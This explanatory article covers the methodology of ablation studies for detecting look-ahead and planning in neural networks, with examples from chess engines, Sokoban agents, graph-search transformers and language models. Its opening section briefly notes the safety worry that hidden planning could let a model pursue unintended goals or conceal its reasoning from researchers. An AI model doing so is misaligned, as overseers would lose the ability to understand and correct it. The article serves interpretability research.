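# Telling lost look-ahead from general damage after removing parts of a neural network

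## What a drop in performance after an ablation can mean

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network and measuring how the network's output changes, to find out what that part does. Several groups have used it to test whether networks that play games or write text plan ahead. When they disable parts that seem to carry information about later steps, performance drops. The drop may mean that the network can no longer take those steps into account, or only that the damage has made it worse at many things.

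The difference between lost look-ahead and general damage matters for AI safety as well as for the study of board games. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) warn that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Researchers who mistake a general-purpose part for a planning mechanism will look for such planning in the wrong place, and disabling the part will make the model worse at everything without showing that it planned. The mistake is easy to make. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked Jenner, the lead researcher of a chess study, about removing the pattern of activity that represented a future move. Jenner said that this often hurt the network's play, but that random changes to the same activity hurt it about as much.

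### Activations, attention heads and channels

A neural network takes in its input, such as a chess position, as a list of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In that network, every square of the board has 768 activations at each of 15 layers.

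Leela, like most language models, is a transformer, a type of network that treats its input as a set of positions. In a text, the positions are pieces of words; in Leela, they are the 64 squares of the chessboard. An attention head moves information between positions. For each pair of positions, it computes a weight, called an attention entry, that sets how much information passes from one to the other. Leela has 24 heads per layer, 360 in all, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

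A convolutional network applies the same arithmetic at every square of a grid. Each of its channels is a grid of activations, one per square, and often marks one kind of thing wherever it occurs. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected the 96 channels of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some channels are active on the target squares, and others on squares from which a box will later move in a particular direction.

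Here, a component is any part that researchers can disable on its own, whether a head, a channel, a single attention entry, or a neuron (the unit that computes one activation).

### Ablation

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers have removed brain tissue for over two hundred years to learn what it does. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, applied it to a network that guides a robot's metal loop along a curved wire. They split the neurons of one layer into ten groups and set each group to zero in turn. Each removal shifted the robot's motion in a consistent direction, so the groups had different roles, but no removal completely eliminated an action. When a network has specialised parts but also tolerates damage, ablations are hard to interpret, because removing an important component may cause only a small drop in performance if other components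 partly duplicate its work.

For a network M, a task T and a set S of disabled components, researchers often reduce the result to one number:

Δ = accuracy of M on T − accuracy of M without S on T

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, measure the importance of an attention head in this way. A large Δ shows that the disabled components are necessary, in the sense that performance fails when researchers disable them in this manner on these inputs. It does not show what function the components serve.

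### Look-ahead, search and memorised responses

A network uses look-ahead when it chooses its present action by computing with representations of later actions or states. In one chess puzzle from the study by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The knight's move gives up a piece and is good only because of the rook's move that follows. In a network that looks ahead, some activations represent the rook's move and raise the probability of the knight's move.

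A network could also play the knight move without representing the rook move. Training on many games may have taught it to associate a certain arrangement of king, pawns and rook with a knight sacrifice, so that it responds only to the current position. Jenner and colleagues give the simpler example of the fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network can learn to play forks from their geometry. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell a memorised response from look-ahead.

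Text raises the same difficulty. A model completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" can choose "rabbit" before it starts the second line and build the line towards that word, or it can write word by word and find a rhyme when it gets to the end. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, both produced a rhyme. Earlier researchers had found signs that Haiku chose its rhyme in advance, but Nainani and colleagues found none in Gemma.

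Researchers may be able to read a later step from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The task requires no planning, but a probe (a small classifier trained to read information out of activations) could probably predict many of the model's future outputs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are compatible with planning from those that causally shape the output. Only an intervention can show that a representation shapes the output, and ablation is the simplest intervention.

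Evidence that an ablation removed look-ahead is not yet evidence that the network searched, because search also requires comparing several lines of play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the idea to human players, who try to look a few moves ahead and then judge the position they reach. Its first example of a program that does this, minimax, follows each candidate move through the opponent's replies and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. A network may follow one line without comparing it with any other, and Jenner and colleagues claim no more than this for Leela. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported evidence that Leela also considers alternative lines. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Sokoban agent that appears to form several plans in parallel and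 to modify infeasible ones.

Testing for look-ahead requires two types of decisions. Look-ahead decisions are ones a network can't make reliably without considering later steps, such as whether to sacrifice a knight in chess. Comparison decisions are of the same kind but can be made from the present state alone, such as whether to capture an undefended queen.

### Five explanations for one result

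In an invented example, a game-playing network solves 80% of a set of look-ahead puzzles. Researchers choose ten attention heads that they believe carry information from later moves to the present one, and set the heads' output to zero. This is the target ablation, which removes the components that supposedly support look-ahead. The network now solves 45% of the puzzles, a drop of 35 percentage points.

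The researchers think the network lost look-ahead. In their view, the ten heads carried information about later moves, and the network fails puzzles that depend on this information because it can no longer use it. But a network can also fail a puzzle with its look-ahead intact. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles that the intact Leela gets wrong even though its intermediate layers find the solution. Look-ahead works normally in these positions, but later layers override its result. An ablation might cause the same kind of failure, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of lost look-ahead than it seems.

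The drop can also reflect a loss of general capacity, because removing any heads leaves a network with less machinery for every task. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), a language model with 1,920 heads solved 64% of a set of mathematics problems. Disabling 512 heads that the researchers thought important for reasoning cut this to 28%, and disabling 512 control heads cut it to 37%. By simple subtraction, 27 of the 36 points lost would have been lost with the control heads too. The number of heads matters a lot, since removing 128 made no significant difference in the same model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, contributed little when researchers removed them one at a time. The chess player in the example would probably lose only a few points if ten random heads out of several hundred were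 removed, but this would have to be measured.

General damage can also look selective, because the harder cases fail first. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged language models at random in four ways: they added noise to the weights, set weights to zero, silenced neurons or removed whole layers. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order each time (median correlation 0.90). Tasks on which the intact model preferred the right answer by a narrow margin tended to fail early, and each additional number in a sum made it more fragile. Suppose a chess network scores the correct move 1 unit above the next-best move in a look-ahead puzzle, and 3 units above it in an easy capture. Damage that takes 2 units off both margins will make the network fail the puzzle but still find the capture, even if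 it has no component for look-ahead. Wang and Bagci limit their claim to short answers, and longer tasks such as writing code did not keep a stable place in the order. Whether chess puzzles follow the same pattern is therefore an open question, but it is plausible enough that a test for lost look-ahead has to allow for it.

The drop may instead come from the value that researchers substitute for a head's output. A head that normally produces large values never outputs zero in training, so the layers after it have not learned to handle a zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, notes that part of an observed effect could come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's computation. Nainani and colleagues ran into a related problem when their interventions sometimes turned a model's output into nonsense. They labelled those cases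 "can't say" and left them out of their counts.

Finally, the ten heads may carry something that every computation needs, such as the positions of the pieces. A network that no longer represents where the rook is cannot plan with it or even make a simple capture with it. Components like this exist. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that each of the four first-layer heads in a small trained transformer had become critical, and attributes this to their role in reading the input. Bair and colleagues found "universal heads" in several language models. Disabling a single one in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on programming and 38 on general language tests. Disabling five heads that the same team had singled out for mathematics lowered the model's scores by 41 points on a set of school word problems but only 1 point on the general tests. In *The Achilles'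 Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues silenced 3 of more than a billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, and its score fell to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried. Silencing as many as 1,000 neurons at random had far less effect. A huge effect from removing a few well-chosen components is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they had a specific function.

### What each explanation predicts

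To help tell the explanations apart, researchers can disable ten randomly chosen heads (a size-matched random ablation), test the target ablation on comparison decisions, or repeat it with another replacement value, such as a head's average output.

| Explanation | Ten random heads, on look-ahead decisions | Target ablation, on comparison decisions | Target ablation with another replacement value |
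|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead was lost | Much smaller loss | Little or no loss | Loss remains |
| General capacity was lost | About the same loss | Clear loss | Loss remains |
| Harder cases failed first | Possibly a small loss, but random damage strong enough to match the target ablation hits look-ahead decisions as hard | Little loss if they are easier, similar loss if they are equally hard | Loss remains |
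| The replacement value disturbed later layers | Anything from small to large, depending on how unusual the value is for each head | Loss likely | Loss shrinks or disappears with a value the head normally produces |
| The heads carry something every computation needs | Much smaller loss | Clear loss | Loss remains |

"Loss remains" assumes that the new value also removes the information the heads carry. If the replacement keeps some of that information, the loss will shrink under any of the explanations.

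No single column is enough to identify lost look-ahead. If the target ablation lowers performance by 35 points and ablating ten random heads lowers it by 3, a loss of general capacity is an unlikely cause, but ablating heads that carry the positions of the pieces could produce the same figures. The comparison decisions help tell lost look-ahead from lost position information. If the intact network solves 95% of them, a fall to 55% under the target ablation would suggest a loss of information that every computation needs, while a fall to 94% would be evidence against that. Even the fall to 94% could reflect general damage that affects harder cases first, because the comparison decisions are probably easier for the network than puzzles it solves 80% of the time.

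Huang ran into this limit with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Disabling the five heads that mattered most for copying a sequence of words reduced the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for five random heads. Huang then tested whether disabling those five heads harmed copying more than arithmetic, and whether the difference was larger than for random heads. The evidence was weak in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274), so general disruption could still explain part of the effect.

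Several causes can also act at once, so the 35-point drop may need to be split into general and selective loss. General loss affects look-ahead decisions and comparison decisions alike. Selective loss is the drop on look-ahead decisions beyond what equally severe general damage would cause. If general damage of that severity would have lowered performance on the puzzles by 20 points, the selective loss is 15 points, and only those 15 can support a claim about look-ahead.

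## Choosing decisions that require look-ahead and decisions that do not

Selective loss can be measured only if the decisions chosen to test look-ahead actually require it. A decision requires look-ahead relative to a class of shallow solvers, which receive the present state and do not compute later ones, if no solver in the class reliably gets it right. The definition is relative because any single decision can be solved without look-ahead. For example, a table that lists one chess position with its best move solves that position without considering any later step.

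"Reliably" has to refer to a family of similar cases, or the one-line table would always count as a shallow solution. Let D be such a family, a\*(x) the correct action in state x, and F the class of shallow solvers. The cases in D require look-ahead if, for x drawn at random from D,

P(f(x) = a\*(x)) ≤ τ for every solver f in F

where τ is a threshold a little above chance. For a comparison decision, at least one solver in F has to be right nearly every time.

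Accuracy from guessing depends on the number of options. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, asked language models for the next step of a proof. On the longest problems, accuracy was about one half with two options and about one quarter with four, as it would be if the models were guessing. An ablation that removed look-ahead completely would also leave a network at about 50% on two-option cases, so a fall from 80% to 50% could mean that the network lost all of its look-ahead.

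### Counting search steps in a graph

The clearest labels come from graph search. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by arrows, called edges. The solver receives the whole graph, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on the way to the goal. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on this task and defined how much look-ahead each case needs. Let P be the path from the start to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths that leave the start and share no other vertex with P. With length measured in edges, the count is

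L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

A solver can stop searching once it has reached the goal or come to the end of every wrong branch, whichever happens sooner. The following graph has one wrong branch:

```
            B ───→ C ───→ D ───→ G  (goal)
          ↗
(start) S
          ↘
            E ───→ F
```

The path to the goal has 4 edges and the wrong branch has 2, so L = min{4, 2} = 2. One step of search reaches B and E, and a second reaches C and F. The branch through E ends at F, and the goal is always reachable in this task, so the answer must be B even though the search has not found G. If the wrong branch had 10 edges, L would be 4, because the solver would have to search as far as G.

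Rameshkumar and colleagues give a procedure for computing the count. It explores all branches one step at a time and stops when it reaches the goal or when every surviving branch began with the same vertex. For the drawn graph it gives 3, because the search needs a third step to find that nothing follows F.

| Length of the wrong branch in the drawn graph | Count by the formula | Count by the procedure |
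|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 1 | 2 |
| 2 edges | 2 | 3 |
| 3 edges | 3 | 4 |
| 4 or more edges | 4 | 4 |

The two counts agree once the wrong branch is at least as long as the path to the goal, so building test cases that way is safest. Saparov and colleagues did this in the graphs they designed for training, where each wrong branch had L or L + 1 edges. A solver that searches fewer than L steps from the start then still has several possible branches and must guess among them.

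It has to guess unless something else in the graph reveals the answer. In a random graph, a neighbour with many outgoing edges tends to lead to more vertices, so choosing it may work better than guessing, even without search. In the first version of the designed graphs, the start was always the only vertex with no incoming edge, and every other vertex had exactly one. Saparov and colleagues added more vertices and edges so that such regularities would not help.

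The size of a graph is a poor guide to how many steps of look-ahead a problem requires. NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems for language models, has a "hard" category whose graphs have at least 26 vertices. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that these problems need at most about 1.8 steps of look-ahead on average. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99% of them.

A solver may also work backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that when only one path leads back from the goal, a model can follow it to the start and then reverse it. In the drawn graph, the solver would go from G to D, C and B without having to choose between branches. This is still look-ahead, because the solver computes later states before it chooses the first step, but L does not measure how far the solver has to go.

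A network with fewer than nine layers can solve a case with L = 9. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so six layers are enough for nine steps and eight layers for 33. The number of steps grows this fast because each vertex can store the set of vertices reachable from it, and each further layer can merge two such sets and double the distance they cover. Saparov and colleagues found this kind of merging in their trained networks, though often with smaller sets than the networks could have merged. A shallow solver should therefore be defined by how many steps it considers, not by how many layers it has.

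### Cases that a weaker network fails

Chess has no such count, so Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network does not. This treats the small network as representative of all shallow solvers, which is a weak assumption because another solver that is just as shallow may solve some of the puzzles it fails.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) gives an example of such a gap in knowledge. On a large sample of beginner puzzles, KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter language model that can only solve chess puzzles, outperformed recent open-source language models trained on chess. The paper attributes this to pattern-matching. Researchers who used one of the losing models as their filter would have mistaken some of the patterns KinGPT knows for look-ahead.

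The chess filter probably let in some gaps of this kind. Jenner and colleagues required the small network to assign low probability to every move the player has to make, including the last. In a puzzle that ends in checkmate, the small network therefore also missed a mate in one, which suggests that it did not recognise the mating pattern. The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. The share in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, rose from 47% to 83%. On such a set, a component that handles sacrifices in general could look like a look-ahead component.

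A network can also miss a solution for reasons other than a lack of knowledge or look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues attributed Leela's overriding of correct solutions to a bias toward safe moves in its late layers, and recovered 71.7% of those solutions by steering the network against this bias. A small network may have similar biases, or it may look ahead a little, in which case the filter discards puzzles that require look-ahead.

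Jenner told Filan that the ablations had no effect on some puzzles, even after filtering. He could explain many of these cases after inspecting them, but granted that his explanations might not convince readers. Leela may solve some of these puzzles without look-ahead. To check whether the weak network fails a puzzle because it lacks knowledge, researchers can give it the position just before the payoff. If it finds the rook's checkmate there but not the knight sacrifice that prepares it, its failure is better evidence that the sacrifice requires look-ahead. Using several kinds of weak solvers, trained on the same games, would also make it less likely that gaps in one network's knowledge will determine the labels.

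### Long solutions and extra computing time

Solution length is easy to measure, but a long solution may contain no decision that requires look-ahead. In a graph that is a single chain, each vertex has only one outgoing edge, so the procedure gives a count of 1 whatever the length. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested language models on chains of up to 1,536 steps, and accuracy still dropped quickly at large depths. When the researchers listed the edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect, so the difficulty was in finding the next edge in a long, shuffled list.

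A chess player can get through a long sequence of checks by reacting to one position at a time, if each check leaves the opponent one legal reply and each new position offers an obvious next check. The first move may still need look-ahead if it gives up a piece to start the sequence. A player who knows a sequence by heart can also play it without look-ahead. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. With minimal reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost an average of about a quarter of a pawn per legal move in these positions. On boards with randomly placed pieces, its legal moves were no better than random ones. A model like this could continue a well-known opening for many moves without looking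 ahead.

Decisions could also be labeled by how much they improve with extra computing time, since looking further ahead takes longer. Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning effort. Its average loss per move, with illegal moves counted as lost games, fell by 77% in the familiar openings and by 65% on the random boards. By this label, the positions a model is most likely to remember would require more look-ahead than those it has never seen. Extra reasoning also reduced illegal moves, which has more to do with applying the rules than with planning. A gain from extra time can justify examining a case more closely, but it can't show whether the model used that time to look ahead.

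### Building comparison decisions

The closest comparison is a slightly edited version of the same decision in which later steps no longer matter. In the drawn graph, researchers can delete the edge from S to E. The correct answer is still B and the path to the goal is unchanged, but a solver now only has to find the one edge leaving S. If an ablation harms performance on the original graph but not on the edited one, the network can still read the graph and output B.

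Chess positions are harder to edit cleanly, because an edit can also change the best move. Without the rook that gives checkmate, the knight sacrifice from the earlier example merely loses a piece. Jenner and colleagues generated small edits automatically for activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from a run on a different input. They added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, and kept the edits that turned Leela away from its original move but hardly affected the small network. These pairs of original and edited positions are a good starting point, but the new best move may require look-ahead too, so researchers would have to run shallow solvers on the edited positions and keep only those that the solvers get right.

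Comparison decisions can also come from later in the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan use star-shaped graphs in which several arms leave the start and the goal lies at the end of one of them. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains that to choose the first vertex, a model has to find the goal, recognise which arm it belongs to and trace that arm back to the start. After that, each vertex has one edge leading onward, and the model only has to find it in the list of edges.

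In an experiment in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a model that failed to learn the task still learned to predict the later vertices from the ones before them, but its accuracy on the first vertex, which requires look-ahead, stayed at chance on new graphs. The later steps therefore qualify as comparison decisions, because a network that can't look ahead still gets them right. In an ablation test, researchers should supply the correct earlier vertices, or a wrong first step will make the later ones wrong too.

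These later steps are also much easier, and general damage may spare them for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching cases on the intact network's confidence. For example, if the intact network gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 in a look-ahead case, they pair that case with a comparison decision where the correct action also gets about 0.8.

Confidence-matched cases have to be difficult for some reason other than later steps. One way to make them may be to use a long, shuffled list of edges, which lowers accuracy without adding any look-ahead in the chains tested by Rameshkumar and colleagues. Hard comparison decisions need more care in chess, where a network may be unsure about a simple capture because the capture allows a strong reply. Confidence-matched cases should therefore pass the same shallow-solver check as edited positions.

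### Could stored patterns replace look-ahead?

Even a carefully chosen test set is finite, so a network that stores enough patterns could solve all of it without looking ahead. For instance, a network that has memorised the knight sacrifice could also learn its exceptions one by one, such as a black piece that guards the rook's square. A small network would fail these puzzles because it has room for fewer patterns. Ablations could also be misleading. A network that relies on such a pattern still needs information about whether the rook's square is safe, and disabling the component that carries this information would make the network miss the sacrifice, just as it would in a network that looks ahead.

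The boundary between stored patterns and a general procedure for following moves is gradual. A pattern may apply to one file of the chessboard, to every file, or to any piece that can give mate, and the most general patterns are hard to distinguish from such a procedure. But when a solution combines familiar steps in a way that no training example did, stored patterns should fail, while a general procedure should still work.

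Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran a test of this type in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed some 2.5 million of about 528 million training positions because a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The trained network completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with piece combinations absent from its training data. So it did not depend on exact piece counts, but the result is weaker evidence against stored tactics, because a board with three queens can still contain an ordinary checkmate. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

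A stricter test would hold out the tactic itself, for example by removing every instance of one kind of sacrifice from training while keeping its individual moves in other contexts. Graph search allows a similar test, because researchers can exclude from training all cases that need more than a chosen amount of look-ahead. Saparov and colleagues trained a network on cases with a look-ahead L of up to 12, and it also handled 13 and 14, but not 15 or more. Stored solutions of a fixed length do not easily explain the success at 13 and 14. The failure at 15 does not show that the network relied on stored patterns, since look-ahead with a limited range would fail there too.

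Failure on unfamiliar chess positions is just as ambiguous. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their random boards differ from opening positions in material and tactical character as well as in familiarity, so the drop in move quality may partly reflect harder positions. It would help to also test decisions that don't require look-ahead on the same unfamiliar boards. If a network still makes simple captures on boards with three queens but misses two-step checkmates there, the strangeness of the boards alone doesn't explain the misses.

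## Disabling a component without disturbing the rest

Even on well-chosen decisions, how researchers disable a component can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. An ablation therefore has to replace the output with some value, which later layers receive. Depending on that value, the same network may work almost normally or fail nearly every test.

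### What each replacement value removes

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits it into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on the current input. Only δ(x) can carry information about the current input to later layers.

Suppose an activation a(x) in a chess network is 12 when a rook could give checkmate on the player's next move and 8 when it could not. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of position, the mean μ is 10 and the deviation δ(x) is +2 or −2. Later layers add a(x) − 10 to the score of the knight sacrifice that prepares the checkmate. In the test position the activation is 12, so the sacrifice's score rises by 2.

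| Replacement | Formula | Value in the example | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | The average and the deviation | A value that may lie outside the component's normal range |
| Mean | μ | 10 | The deviation | The average |
| Random input (resample ablation) | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | 8 or 12 | The link to the present input | A normal value that may be false here |
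| Minimally changed input (activation patching) | a(x̃), with x̃ an edited copy of x | 8 | Whatever differs between x and x̃ | Everything that x and x̃ share |

The mean depends on the reference set. If researchers averaged only over puzzles that contain the rook's checkmate, the mean would be 12, and the ablation would change nothing. They should therefore average over look-ahead and comparison decisions together. A mean can also be a value the component never takes, like 10 in this example.

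A value from a random input is always one the network has produced, but it may not fit the current position. In half the draws, later layers would receive an 8 and treat the checkmate as unavailable, while in the rest they would receive a 12, which happens to be correct. Single draws are therefore noisy, so researchers need to average over many.

Activation patching removes the least information. If x̃ differs from x by one pawn, a patched component still carries the positions of all the other pieces. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a partial ablation, because the new value still depends on the present input. Replacing the component's value with zero, the mean or a random input's value is a total ablation, because none of these depends on the present input. Patching shows whether a component carries the difference between two inputs, but not how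 the network performs without the component's information.

### Damage from unfamiliar values

In the example, writing zero lowers the score of the sacrifice by 10, whereas a position without the checkmate lowers it by only 2. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place replacement values on a common scale. With m as the midpoint between a(x) and a(x̃), their formula for a replacement value v can be written as

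λ = (v − m) / (a(x) − m)

The normal value gives λ = 1, a value with no information gives 0, and the value from the edited input gives −1. In the example, setting the component to zero gives λ = (0 − 10)/(12 − 10) = −5. This sends the opposite information about the checkmate at five times its normal strength, when the researcher meant to delete it. Ahmad and colleagues point out that under the usual methods this strength depends on the data and differs for every pair of inputs. Setting a component to zero is harmless if its value is often near zero anyway.

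Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts information that may make the network treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the information other components carry. Such a conflict can produce activations in later layers that never occurred in training, so the network never learned to respond sensibly to them. A large drop in performance may therefore be weak evidence of the component's normal role.

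To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X; a) is its output with the component set to a constant a, and L measures the difference between them. The constant with the lowest expected loss is a\*. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than a\*, because each one draws the component's value independently of the input, which makes its expected loss an average of the expected losses of constants. Since every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the input, any loss beyond that of a\* must come from spoofing.

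Optimal ablation raised the loss much less than the usual methods did in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that with values from random inputs. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured was therefore due to the inserted value. However, if researchers fit the optimal constant on look-ahead puzzles alone, it may, like the mean, supply the answer that most of those puzzles share.

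*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports an extreme case in image models. These models have register tokens, extra positions that correspond to no part of the image. In one model, zeroing the registers cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but replacing them with their mean, with matched noise or with values from other images left accuracy at about 62%. Mean replacement could still reveal a real dependence. Applying it to the position that summarises the whole image cut accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

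A random control would not have revealed the problem with the registers. Zeroing four random image positions lowered performance by at most about 1 point in the models of this size, so the registers would have looked unusually important by comparison. Comparing with random components does not correct for a bad replacement value, because the same value can be ordinary for one component and extreme for another.

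Zero ablation is not always misleading. When Bair and colleagues set their five mathematics heads to mean values instead of zeros, performance on school word problems fell by 36.3 points instead of about 41. That difference is well within the variation between samples, so the replacement value is unlikely to explain the drop, though zero ablation alone could not have shown this.

### Silent vectors in a chess-playing language model

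Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, compared six conditions in a language model that plays chess. A language model normally turns its final activations into a word, which becomes its next input. This model skips the word at four positions and feeds the activations straight back in. Many researchers regard activations fed back this way as a scratchpad that the model uses while reasoning.

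Kshirsagar started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate written explanations and good moves for 12,002 chess positions. Further training replaced each of the first two sections of every explanation with two silent vectors. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well. Illegal moves, unreadable answers and false claims of checkmate received the lowest score, and legal moves scored higher the closer they came to the best move of the chess engine Stockfish. On 100 fixed test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% before reinforcement learning to 61% after.

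Kshirsagar put something different in the four silent positions in each condition and counted the legal moves. When rerun for this comparison, the intact model produced 58% legal moves after reinforcement learning, which differs from the earlier figure because of small numerical differences between runs.

| Content of the four silent positions | Before reinforcement learning, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards |
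|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over 30 other boards | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the same length as the fixed one | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| The embedding of a padding token | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

Replacing the silent vectors with zeros cut legality from 58% to 9%, but most of that drop must have come from the zeros themselves. Removing the positions altogether also deletes any information they held, and it lowered legality by 2 points on 1,000 boards (p = 0.021). The fixed vector and the noise had no detectable effect even on that larger sample (p = 0.82 and p = 0.13). Comparing only the intact model and the zeros would have wrongly suggested that the model uses its silent vectors to find a legal move.

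The form of the failures supports this explanation. With zeros, only 19% of the answers on 1,000 boards had the required format, compared with 100% for the intact model. By division, about 59% of the correctly formatted answers contained a legal move, close to the intact model's 56.7%. The zeros therefore seem to have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format more than its knowledge of the rules, although the boards on which it could still do so may have been easier.

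The padding token was meant to be a fairer test than removal because it keeps the sequence at its normal length. It lowered performance by 10.6 points, five times as much as removal did. Padding tokens fill unused space, and the model had learned to ignore them, so making it attend to one created another unfamiliar input.

Kshirsagar also found that the silent vectors hardly changed from board to board. Their average cosine similarity was 0.992, where 1 means that vectors point in the same direction. The vectors therefore held little information about the position that a replacement could remove, which helps explain why the fixed vector made no difference. The random vectors are the more demanding test because they do not preserve the direction of the originals.

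The experiment measures whether the model's moves are legal, not whether it looks ahead. The intact model matched Stockfish's first choice on only 9 or 10% of boards, about as often as Kshirsagar would expect from random legal moves. It had little skill at choosing moves to lose, so the results cannot show whether silent vectors could support look-ahead in a stronger player. The results also come from one training run per stage. Kshirsagar used 1,000 boards to repeat only the test done after reinforcement learning, so small effects before that stage could have gone undetected.

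Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because when the disabled component was replaced with zeros, the model kept 9 of 58 legal moves after training and only 1 of 48 before. But the absolute loss was about the same, at 49 points after training and 47 before.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, saw the same ordering in a model that solves mathematics problems, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the silent step helps the model solve them. They tested the model only on problems it had solved using silent vectors, so its accuracy started at 100%. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when they replaced the vectors with zeros, 81.0% when they skipped the silent step, and 90.5% when they used random vectors of normal length.

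The two studies' results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, replacing the vectors with zeros greatly exaggerated how much the model depended on their content. But random vectors did some harm in the mathematics model and no detectable harm in the chess model, so the mathematics model may use some of that content. How much it uses is uncertain, because the score started at 100%, so any disturbance that changed an answer could only lower it. The 19.0-point drop from skipping the step may also reflect lost computing time or an unfamiliar sequence.

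### When later components compensate

An ablation can also understate a component's role if later layers compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In several cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right word, and late layers that normally lower the leading word's score did so less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, so it did not learn to compensate that way.

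The same thing happens with single attention heads in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the difference between what a head adds directly to the right word's score and how far that score falls when the head is disabled. If a head adds 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by 0.2, later computation has made up 0.3. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

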